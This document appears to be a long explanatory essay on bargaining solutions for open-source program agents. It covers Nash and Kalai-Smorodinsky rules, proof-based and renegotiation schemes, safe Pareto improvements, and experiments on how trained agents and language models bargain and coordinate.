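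For example, Alice's program could lower Bob's maximum by 0.1 for every unit she falls short of 5. Bob would then get 2.33 if his program also used the Nash solution, 2.26 if it used Kalai-Smorodinsky, and 1.93 if it claimed his ideal outcome. Since the penalty trades one player's utility against the other's, a careful programmer would define it using fractions of each player's gain, so that it didn't depend on the units.

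Defenders of the version without a penalty replied that both players do better under it when they sincerely disagree, and that punishing someone for their view of fairness looks a lot like blackmail. An opponent whose code shows that it never gives in to blackmail would not change its view to avoid the penalty. Another commenter expected penalties to shrink toward zero as agents became better at reading each other's code.

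Yudkowsky wants a penalty because some programs in a population will be gullible and accept any claim about what is fair. If Bob claims that his ideal outcome is fair, he gains 1⅓ from each gullible program he meets. Without a penalty, he loses nothing against firm programs, so a single gullible program makes exaggerating profitable. If every programmer in Bob's and Alice's positions reasons this way, their exaggerating programs eventually meet each other and lose nearly all the gains. With the penalty of 0.1, Bob loses 0.4 against each firm program, so exaggerating is profitable only if more than about 23% of programs are gullible.

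This argument seems decisive for a program that will face many opponents, because Bob loses only 0.07 to the penalty when he honestly prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. Neither version prevents every form of pressure. Armstrong pointed out that the outcome lies inside the frontier, so the players can still bargain over how to improve it and can use threats when they do.

### Finding the compromise by proof

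Proof-searching programs can carry out Armstrong's version without exchanging messages. Each program accepts any outcome that gives the opponent no more than the program's own fair outcome does. The programs have to find the best outcome that both accept, which they can do as follows.

1. Both programs draw the same grid over the feasible set, with lines at the payoffs that the players get from efficient outcomes in the table.
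2. Both put the grid points in the same order, starting with those that are the most grid lines away from the fallback.
3. Each program goes down the list and skips the points that it doesn't accept. At every other point, it searches for a proof that the opponent will play its part of that outcome, and plays its own part if it finds one.
4. Each search uses stronger axioms than the last. The first adds to Peano arithmetic the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the second adds the assumption that this larger system is consistent, and so on.
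5. If every search fails, the program plays the fallback.

The stronger axioms are necessary because a program reaches the second point only if its first search fails. To predict what the opponent does there, it must prove that the opponent's first search failed too. No consistent system of this kind can prove that one of its own searches fails, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. The next system up can prove it. This is also why both programs must test the same point at the same level. If Alice's program tested a deal at level 3 and Bob's tested it at level 5, the circular argument that lets two FairBots cooperate would fail.

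Suppose the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0,0), (2,3) and (3,2). The fair outcome is (3,2) under the first program's bargaining solution and (2,3) under the second's. The list begins with (3,2), (2,3) and (2,2).

- At (3,2), the second program skips, because the first player would get more than 2. The first program searches for a proof and fails.
- At (2,3), the first program skips and the second one's search fails.
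- At (2,2), both programs search. By Löb's theorem both succeed, and each player gets 2.

The method extends to any number of players, but it depends heavily on the grid. In the Alice and Bob game, the table contains no payoff for Alice between 1 and 6. If the grid contained only the table's payoffs, the best point acceptable to both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky program would be (1,2), where Alice gains nothing. A finer grid solves this, but both programs need to use the same one.

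The order of the points can also cause conflict. Suppose each program is generous, so that Alice's uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob's uses Nash. Both then accept every point on the frontier between the two solutions, and the order determines which one they choose. Each player would like the list to start at the end that favors them.

In one variation, the programs share only a list of possible products of the players' gains instead of a grid, from the largest feasible product down to zero. For each product on the list, each program proposes the point with that product on the edge of what it considers acceptable. In the triangle, the programs propose (3,2) and (2,3) when the product is 6, and both propose (2,2) when it is 4. Before proposing any points, they check whether their requests leave something over and, if so, scale up both players' gains by the same factor. With a fine enough list,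 the generous programs in the last paragraph would reach about (4.59, 2.47), between the two solutions.

The programs still have to share the list, the fallback and the convention for matching proof levels. But a fine enough list doesn't favor either player, so agreeing on it is more like agreeing on a programming language than like bargaining.

### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes Yudkowsky's rule without proof levels. Each player has a *fair set* of outcomes that it does not treat as exploiting it. The players choose an outcome that is in every player's fair set, such that no other outcome in all of these sets is better for everyone.

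The programs' fair sets always overlap if each set meets three conditions. Whatever the other players do, the player must have a response that makes the outcome fair by its own standard, any mixture of two such responses must also be fair, and the fair responses must not change abruptly as the others' behavior changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, then guarantees an outcome that lies in every fair set. In the Alice and Bob game, the limits that Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky place on the opponent's payoff both meet these conditions, because each player can always hold the other below the limit by defecting.

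The second example in *Cooperative Oracles* shows how much a penalty reduces the players' payoffs. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets twice the other's probability of cooperating minus their own, so mutual cooperation gives 1 each. Both players are biased, and each thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give that player 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, that player also requires the other to get less than 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit of the shortfall.

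If both players get the same payoff u, the condition is u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u = 23/30, or about 0.77. Both therefore cooperate with probability 0.77. They would each get 0.8 without the penalty and 1 if neither were biased, so their bias lowers their payoffs much more than the penalty does.

The theorem shows that a suitable outcome exists, but a program also has to find it. The natural setting for this gives programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. There may also be more than one suitable outcome. If one player unconditionally cooperates and considers every resulting outcome fair, the other can cooperate with any probability and the result will be efficient. Two real programs would need a further rule to choose among these outcomes.

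### Experiments with trained agents

Stastny and colleagues also tested what happens when developers train AI agents separately with different norms of fairness. They used four repeated games. The prisoner's dilemma and a game where players collect colored coins on a grid have one obvious way to cooperate, while the other two games have several.

One of these is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach they get (4,1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2,2), and otherwise they get nothing. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky is best for the player who gets less, and a coin toss between them is the Nash solution. The other is a coin game where the players must collect some coins together. Collecting only those coins maximizes the total but benefits one player more, and the other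 player can catch up by taking some coins alone.

The researchers trained some agents to maximize the total reward and others to maximize the total minus a penalty for inequality. The main algorithm also trained agents to punish opponents that departed from the expected behavior. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, performance fell slightly when the agents had been trained to maximize the same quantity and sharply when they had not.

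The table gives the scores for the asymmetric coin game, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the norms and 0 is complete failure.

| One player's norm | Other maximizes total | Other dislikes inequality | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents followed different norms, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which norm. Each agent's norm probably favored that agent in the low-scoring case and the other agent in the high-scoring case. Two programs that are too generous can also reach a deal more easily than two that are too demanding. Part of the loss in score came from agents mistaking some moves that followed the other norm for defection and punishing them.

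The agents in the last row and column could follow either norm. If such an agent detected that its opponent was following the other norm, it chose again at random between the two. It punished only behavior that fit neither norm. Making one player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player was flexible.

But opponents can exploit an agent that accepts either norm. If an opponent accepts only the inequality norm, the agent ends up following it, so a developer who prefers that norm has an incentive to train a stubborn agent. Offering several deals in turn has the same weakness. The experiments used small neural networks trained on one game at a time, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's language models would bargain. The incentive to be stubborn, however, doesn't depend on the agents' ability.

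### Renegotiation

The acceptance rule requires each program to include a standard of fairness. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask what players can achieve if each does what seems best given their beliefs about the other's program, even if those beliefs are wrong. They propose adding a second stage to the default, their term for the program a player would otherwise have submitted.

1. The program checks whether its opponent also has a renegotiation stage. If not, it runs its default.
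2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players. If the proposals match, the programs play it. Otherwise they do what the defaults would have done.

In the scheduling example, if both programs propose slot 3 at the second stage, each principal gets 1 instead of missing the meeting and getting nothing. Adding this stage to both programs can't make either principal worse off, whatever the defaults were. A change with this property is called a *safe Pareto improvement*.

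Each player also has to want to add the renegotiation stage without knowing whether the other will. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding it is at least as good for a player as leaving it out if the player is certain that no opponent will treat a program worse for being willing to renegotiate.

If the proposals must match, the original problem returns on a smaller scale. The programs can reduce it by each announcing a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other's set, and then choosing an efficient outcome that is in both sets. They need a common rule for this choice, but neither player has a reason to prefer one rule to another, because each can adjust the announced set to compensate. Armstrong's version of the acceptance rule fits this scheme. If Alice's program announces every improvement that gives Bob at most 2⅓, and Bob's announces every improvement that gives Alice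 at most 4.26, the only efficient point in both sets is (4.26, 2⅓).

The main theorem guarantees each player at least their worst payoff on the Pareto frontier. Suppose Alice's program demands her favorite efficient outcome. It can safely accept other outcomes too if Bob gets no more from them than he would by conceding completely, because these give him no reason to hold out. If Bob's program does the same, the two sets of accepted outcomes overlap. This is in effect Armstrong's version applied to the greediest possible ideas of fairness.

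The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In the game where Alice and Bob each yield or insist, her favorite outcome is (6,2) and his is (3,5), so the guarantee is (3,2). This is much better than the (0,1) they get if both insist. In the original Alice and Bob game, each player's worst payoff on the part of the frontier that both would accept is 1, so the theorem guarantees them no more than they already get by defecting.

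The proof also makes the strong assumption that each player is certain that adding these outcomes won't cause the opponent to withdraw others. And it assumes that players who are indifferent announce more outcomes rather than fewer.

More rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems there are always beliefs under which the players end up only slightly above that guarantee, even if every round improves the outcome for both. In their example, each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the final round, so both offer as little as possible in every round and neither gets the concession it expected.

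### Safe Pareto improvements in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. The Center worries that two AIs could each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before either could verify what the other had done. Safe Pareto improvements are attractive here because the AIs can make a failed negotiation less destructive without agreeing on what is fair or lowering their demands.

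The agenda lists several doubts about the 2024 theorem. An opponent that knows it can always get the guaranteed minimum has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behavior might solve this, but nobody has confirmed that the mathematics works. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might also demand more from agents known to be willing to do so. The theorem covers only programs submitted simultaneously, so it's unclear what happens when one side commits first.

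If failure becomes less harmful, players may also make higher demands from the start, just as customers with insurance may take more risks. Opponents would then agree to a safe improvement only if it didn't have this effect. The agenda describes two possible conditions. One is that a player's demands must not depend on whether the opponent takes part in the improvement, and the other is that they must not depend on whether the player *expects* the opponent to take part. Which condition is necessary remains an open question.

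*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a method that doesn't involve reading code. The players commit in advance to actions that depend on the result of a *token game*, in which they might, for instance, each secretly write down a word and then reveal their words at the same time. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original game but every outcome is at least as good for both players, they should play it as they would have played the original, and neither can end up worse off.

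This kind of improvement existed in 9% of 350,000 random two-player games. The figure rose to 11% if the players could also commit to destroying some of their own payoff, and to 46% if they could pay each other. However, most of the improvements with payments could benefit only one of the players.

When payments between the players aren't enough, they can involve an outsider. For example, in the game where Alice and Bob yield or insist, if payoffs are in money, they total 8 unless both insist, when they total 1. The players could agree to write "yield" or "insist" instead of doing it, and always play an outcome with a total of 8. If both write "insist", they still get only 0 and 1, and the remaining 7 goes to whoever holds a contract for it. Alice and Bob sell this contract to an outsider beforehand and split the price.

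Under the game's randomized equilibrium, both players insist 20% of the time, so the contract is worth 1.4 and each player gains 0.7. Their expected payoffs rise from (3.6, 3) to (4.3, 3.7), which is the highest total they can get. Neither player has to say which equilibrium they expect, but the buyer needs some idea of how likely they are to clash. The buyer also must not be able to influence how they play, and the players must not make other commitments before the sale, because the players could use those commitments to make a clash more likely and raise the price.

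The theory is much less helpful in the original Alice and Bob game. Both players expect (1,1) without a deal, so every outcome that improves on it for both is a safe improvement. That includes all four solutions, so the players still have to choose a point on the frontier.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the choice among safe improvements as a bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. When payments were possible, the players wanted different improvements in about 8% of the random games, or 18% of those where an improvement existed. Players also got a smaller share of their largest possible gain at the Nash solution when payments were allowed. The results were similar under the Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal-gains and largest-total solutions, but two programs would still have to use the same solution.

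## Could one solution become a shared default?

Programs with different targets need extra mechanisms to cooperate, so it would help if most programmers chose the same bargaining solution without consulting each other. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can coordinate this way on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026).

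A bargaining solution could serve as a default if it met four requirements. Programmers must be able to find it independently, it must return exactly one outcome, and a program must be able to compute it. Finally, nobody should gain by submitting a program that doesn't follow it when everyone else's programs do.

With two players, almost any rule meets the last requirement, because a program that departs from the shared target gets only the fallback. The requirement is harder to meet in larger groups. Suppose Alice and Bob can earn 10 units of money together, Carol can add nothing, and all three get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives each of them 3⅓, but Alice and Bob would do better to leave Carol out and take 5 each. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that the Nash solution can be unstable in this way.

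The ROSE value can return several points in games without payments, and the CoCo value needs an exchange rate that both programmers agree on. For two players, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions each return one answer, which a program can find with simple arithmetic once it has the frontier. With three players, the Nash target can be irrational, so the programs would also need the same rounding rule. For example, if the gains are x, 2 − x and 1 + x, their product is largest at x = (1 + √7)/3. The hard part is getting programmers to settle on the same rule independently, and the Nash solution has the strongest case for being that rule.

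### The case for the Nash solution

The argument runs as follows.

1. A programmer who can't consult the other side should pick a rule that the other side is likely to find too.
2. People are more likely to find a rule if many different lines of reasoning lead to it.
3. More lines of reasoning lead to the Nash solution than to any other.
4. Each programmer can expect the other to notice this, which gives both a further reason to choose it.

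Step 3 rests on a large literature in which both Nash's original axioms and several models of haggling lead to his solution. In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the negotiator less willing to risk a breakdown concedes next. Suppose Alice demands (6,2) and Bob demands (3,3). Compared with mutual defection, Alice gains 5 under her own proposal and 2 under his, so she would rather hold out than accept his as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 60%. Bob gains 2 under his proposal and 1 under hers, so his limit is 50%, and he concedes. If he moves to (4.2, 2.6), her limit drops to 36% and his to 37.5%, so she concedes next. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that the player who concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains, so the concessions lead to the Nash solution.

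In another model, the players take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small risk that talks collapse and both defect. If the risk is 10%, Alice proposes (5.21, 2.26) and Bob proposes (4.79, 2.40). Each proposal gives the other player 90% of what that player would gain from their own proposal, which is just enough for them to accept. The two proposals therefore have the same product of gains. As the risk shrinks, the proposals get closer, and they can only meet where the product is largest. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) prove this convergence in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, along with a similar result for players who are impatient instead of afraid of a breakdown.

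Nash proposed a third model in 1953. Both players name a demand simultaneously, and they get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. Every efficient division is then an equilibrium. But if the players are slightly unsure where the frontier lies, a larger demand is a little less likely to succeed. Each player raises their demand until a further 1% increase would lower the chance of success by 1%. At that point, moving along the frontier raises one player's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's, which is the condition for the Nash solution. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, derives the same solution without a bargaining process, from three conditions on what each player believes about the other's choice.

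The Nash solution can also be derived from fairness. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a principle from the theory of justice. A fair rule should reject an outcome if swapping the two players' payoffs would leave both worse off than some other feasible outcome. This eliminates the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the Alice and Bob game. If we change Bob's units by multiplying his gains by 2.5, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives gains of (3.26, 3.95) and Nash gives (4, 3.33). Swapping the Kalai-Smorodinsky gains produces (3.95, 3.26), which is worse for both players than the Nash solution. Such units exist for any outcome with a smaller product of gains than the Nash solution, so a scale-free rule that follows the principle has to select the Nash solution.

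Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) derives the Nash solution in another way, starting from the CoCo value. It applies a decomposition similar to the CoCo value's to bargaining problems, turns it into an axiom, and proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-free rule that satisfies the axiom.

### Are the routes independent?

These derivations of the Nash solution all depend on independence of scale, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share an assumption. Mariotti's and Rachmilevitch's results assume it directly, as Nash's axioms do. The haggling models get it from expected utility, because each compares a gain with a probability of losing it, and such comparisons don't depend on units. Maximizing a product is a natural choice for a rule that has to ignore units, since multiplying Bob's utility by 10 multiplies every product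 by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

Two programmers who can't agree on units of utility need a scale-free rule anyway, so this shared premise is less of a weakness for open-source agents than it seems. But Kalai-Smorodinsky is also scale-free, so the premise doesn't determine which solution to use.

The routes also all assume equal bargaining strength. In the model with alternating offers, a more patient player gets a better deal. In a variant of the demand game where the players divide any unclaimed surplus by a fixed rule, the result is a weighted Nash solution, and that rule determines the weights. A programmer who believed Alice was in the stronger position could therefore use the same reasoning to arrive at (6,2). And every route takes the feasible set and the disagreement point as given.

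There is probably a selection effect as well. Economists already knew Nash's formula when they built most of these models, and many were trying to justify it. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers when searching for the Nash solution as for Kalai-Smorodinsky, but concedes that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

Treutlein needs a rule that agents in distant parts of the universe could find without communicating. Such agents, Treutlein argues, would look for plausible axioms and a simple formula, and maximizing the product of gains is so simple that most of them would discover it early. Treutlein calls this reasoning informal, a judgment of what seems psychologically plausible. It can't rely on the Nash solution's fame on Earth, because distant agents have never heard of Nash. But two human programmers have read the same textbooks, so the solution's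 fame gives each a good reason to expect the other to choose it.

### Choosing a solution as a game

Van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) treats the choice between solutions as a game. Each player picks a rule that is efficient, symmetric and scale-free, and that responds to risk aversion in the usual way. The rule determines what its player demands. If the demands are incompatible, the players delete every outcome that gives either player more than that player demanded, and apply their rules again to the remaining outcomes.

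Suppose Alice picks Nash and Bob picks Kalai-Smorodinsky.

1. Alice demands 5 and Bob demands 2.58, which is more than the frontier allows.
2. After the deletions, (5, 2⅓) is still available. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Nash solution stays there and Alice still demands 5.
3. Alice's ideal payoff is now 5 instead of 6½, and Bob's is 2.58 instead of 3⅔. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (4.66, 2.45), so Bob's demand falls to 2.45.
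4. In the next round his demand falls to 2.39, and it continues toward 2⅓, where the demands become compatible.

Alice gets the full Nash payoff. She would have gotten 4.26 if both had picked Kalai-Smorodinsky, so she gains by switching, and both picking Kalai-Smorodinsky is not an equilibrium. Van Damme proves that the Nash solution is the only rule in this class that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

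Van Damme's theorem depends on how the players resolve incompatible demands. If they instead guaranteed each player the lower of the two payoffs that the rules assign, here (4.26, 2.33), and used that as the disagreement point for dividing the rest, both rules would select (4.63, 2.46). Bob would then do better by picking Kalai-Smorodinsky against Nash than by also picking Nash, so a pair of Nash programs would no longer be in equilibrium. For programs that search for only one target, any shared rule is stable. The theorem therefore favors Nash only if programmers have already agreed on van Damme's procedure.

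### The case against the Nash solution

People who know several solutions can choose whichever one suits them. Nalebuff shows in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* that even Nash's axioms leave room for this. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, Abe wants only two thirds, and neither gets any if they disagree. If they apply the axioms to what each gains over disagreement, each gets half. If they apply them to what each gives up compared with their ideal, Abe gets a third and Bea gets two thirds. Both applications are valid, so Abe will argue from gains and Bea from sacrifices.

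Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same answer from both players' perspectives. Under a weaker form of the independence axiom, all such rules select a point between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the outcome that maximizes the sum of the players' normalized gains. In the Alice and Bob game, this range runs from (4.26, 2.58) to (6, 2). Adding an axiom about reciprocity leaves only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kalai-Smorodinsky therefore has an elegant defense of its own, and "give both players the same fraction of what they could hope for" is at least as easy to state as "maximize the product of the gains".

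These are not the only simple scale-free rules. Steinerberger compares them with several others, including two whose answers for Alice and Bob also fall between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

| Rule | How it picks the outcome | Result for Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 5, 2.33 |
| Continuous Raiffa | Tiny steps, each giving the players gains in proportion to the most they could still get | 4.69, 2.44 |
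| Equal area | The line from the disagreement point to the outcome cuts the set of possible gains into halves | 4.53, 2.49 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the largest possible gains | 4.26, 2.58 |

Steinerberger finds that the equal-area rule lies almost exactly on a straight line between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, where the distance between two rules is the largest distance between their answers. He argues that this makes it a more credible compromise. But for programmers trying to guess each other's choice, it is just another plausible candidate.

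A more serious problem is that agreeing on the Nash solution doesn't determine which fallback to use. Treutlein shows that if each player may choose a fallback as a threat, the solution can leave a player worse off than an existing equilibrium would. This happens to Alice in the game where she and Bob yield or insist. She gets 3.5 with threats, but 3.6 in the game's randomized equilibrium, which requires no agreement. A programmer in her position therefore has little reason to accept the version with threats as a default.

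The ROSE value resists free threats, so it would be an attractive default for games with payments if programmers could agree on an exchange rate. But it is much less well known, and no comparable set of independent arguments leads to it.

### What people do

Without payments, Alice prefers the Nash solution and Bob prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky, but both would rather choose the same solution than fail to match. Experiments suggest that people are bad at coordinating in this situation, even when the difference between the options is tiny.

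Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether prominent labels help people coordinate. In one game, they asked each participant to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student, with both choosing between the same two Chicago skyscrapers. When matching paid both players equally, people often coordinated on the more prominent label. When payoffs differed even slightly, so that each player preferred to match on a different label, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match. The failures varied with the size of the difference in a way that suggests people reasoned a few steps ahead about each other instead of playing an equilibrium.

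Higher stakes don't seem to help people coordinate in asymmetric games. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payoffs improved coordination in symmetric games but made no difference in asymmetric ones, where people matched about as often as they would in the game's randomized equilibrium.

The same benchmark illustrates the danger for Alice and Bob. Suppose they choose only between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, and each gets 1 if their choices differ. In the randomized equilibrium, Alice picks Nash 54% of the time and Bob picks it 45% of the time. They match just under half the time, and their expected payoffs are 2.80 and 1.72. Either would be much better off always agreeing to the other's preferred solution.

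These experiments are evidence about programmers more than about programs. Two people who have settled on a rule can still misjudge a payoff or lose their nerve, whereas two programs with the same function and inputs will match exactly. The difficulty is for programmers to choose the same function without having seen each other's code. The experiments also tested labels, but Crawford and colleagues note that Schelling allowed for focal points that come from the payoffs themselves, from communication or from precedent. A bargaining solution is calculated from payoffs, and a famous one also has precedent, so it might work better than a label such as the name of a building. But programmers choosing between two famous solutions would face the same conflict of interest that made the labels less effective.

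Other experiments tested which division people choose. Suppose two people divide 60 tokens, each worth 2 cents to the first person and 1 cent to the second. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 30 tokens, regardless of the difference in value. Equal gains in money would give the first player 20 tokens, and equal sacrifices would give that player 40. Nalebuff reports that participants in a similar experiment, by Nydegger and Owen in 1974, came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains, though economists more often cite that experiment for the opposite result, that the pairs equalized their money. In a game that Roth and Malouf ran in 1979, eight of the nine results that Nalebuff lists were at or near equal gains. On either reading, people compared money across players, which scale-free rules exclude.

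Steinerberger also cites experiments by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred outcomes closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than to the Nash solution. Human behavior therefore gives little support to the Nash solution as a natural meeting point, at least for people who aren't using its formula.

### What language models do

If language models write or act as the programs, their own bargaining habits matter, and in symmetric bargaining they tend to ask for modest shares. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In a game where two players each demand part of a fixed sum, Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41%, and when models from different companies played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Two models that each demand 41% will always reach a deal, but they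 leave 18% of the sum unclaimed. When one player could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

Asymmetric games are more informative here because an even split can be a mistake in them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over shared resources that they needed for different projects. The models requested identical quantities in 12.5% of rounds, ranging from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Nearly half of the rounds with identical requests had a suboptimal outcome. The models seem to have used the even split as a polite shortcut instead of finding out what the other side needed.

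*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) varied the gap between two agents' valuations. When the gap was small, the agents behaved as if they were in identical positions, even though one of them had to give up its more profitable response. When the gap was large, each essentially did whatever was best for itself. The change was sudden. None of the four bargaining solutions jumps like this, since they all adjust to the players' payoffs even when their positions are nearly equal.

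Comparisons with people don't show the models converging on a particular rule either. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people conceded for the sake of fairness, while language models made cautious offers and accepted most of what they received. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies and finds that models are usually either fairer than people or closer to equilibrium play, which can be opposite tendencies. In one of the studies, on take-it-or-leave-it offers, models with stronger reasoning behaved less like people and came closer to the theoretical solution.

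Models have focal points that partly overlap with people's. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions that earlier researchers had asked groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but they were clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural associations mattered more. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first item in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Models from the same family matched each other much more often than models from different families.

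Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players on a board each decide separately which of them should get each disk. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The largest model tested, GPT-oss-120B, did about as well against recorded human choices as a rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. With the basic instructions, it averaged 28.5 points and the people it faced averaged 32.0. A smaller model from the same family earned about as much, but the people it faced averaged only 18.8. So a visible cue, distance, can settle a conflict of interest if both sides use it. A payoff table has no such cue, so a published solution would have to take its place.

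None of these experiments involves reading the other side's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did have language models submit programs that could read each other, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. The best model they tested identified with 88% accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent. But both games are symmetric, so mutual cooperation was the obvious target. No published experiment seems to have had language models write open-source agents for a game like Alice and Bob's, though one would be easy to run.

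### Setting a default by convention

A standards body, a trade association or a large developer could publish a rule and invite everyone to use it, so that programmers don't have to guess. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study this kind of problem with an example in which two companies choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form language, one company gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If the formats differ, each company loses 2. In the randomized equilibrium, the companies match less than half the time, and their combined payoff averages 1.83, compared with 8 whenever they match.

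A mediator could solve this by promising a bonus of 8 to either company if it chooses free-form language and the other doesn't. Free-form language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

The same method would work for bargaining solutions. Suppose a sponsor promises a bonus to anyone who submits a Nash program when the other player submits a Kalai-Smorodinsky program. A bonus above 3.26 for Alice and above 1.58 for Bob would make Nash the better choice for both. But the sponsor could equally promise bonuses for Kalai-Smorodinsky, so the sponsor decides whether Alice or Bob benefits. A neutral sponsor could instead pick the rule for each game by a public coin toss. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that open-source and decentralized settings often have no authority that could enforce payments.

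A company would lobby for the default that favors the role its programs usually play. If they usually played Alice's role, it would prefer Nash in games without money and ROSE in games with payments at an exchange rate of 1. If they usually played Bob's, it would prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky and CoCo, respectively. A company that expected to play both roles equally often, with payoffs measured in its own units, would average 3.67 under Nash, 3.42 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and 4 under a rule that always selected mutual cooperation.

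Some advantages don't average out in this way. A company with better alternatives than its partners in almost every negotiation benefits from a rule that gives weight to the fallback, whichever role it plays. A company that can harm others while losing little itself benefits from a rule that counts threats. Weaker companies would have good reason to oppose both rules.

Developers could also create a default by training their models to use the same rule. Models coordinate better within families, which suggests that this could work to some extent, but habits acquired in training may not last. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's. Models from different developers may also interpret the same convention differently. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang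 and colleagues had three models announce their moves before playing. Some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, which led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

Code avoids much of this ambiguity. A published standard could include the function, with a version number, and two programs could check that they both use it. The standard would have to specify the rule, the list of available actions, the fallback, the rounding, and how to choose among strategies that reach the same target. The list of actions matters less under the Nash solution, because irrelevant options don't change its target.

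Companies could probably agree on a standard most easily before they knew which positions they would occupy. Once they had adopted one, it could be hard to change. If nearly every program Bob meets uses the Nash solution, he does better to accept 2⅓ than to insist on Kalai-Smorodinsky and get 1, even if most programmers in his position would have preferred a different standard.
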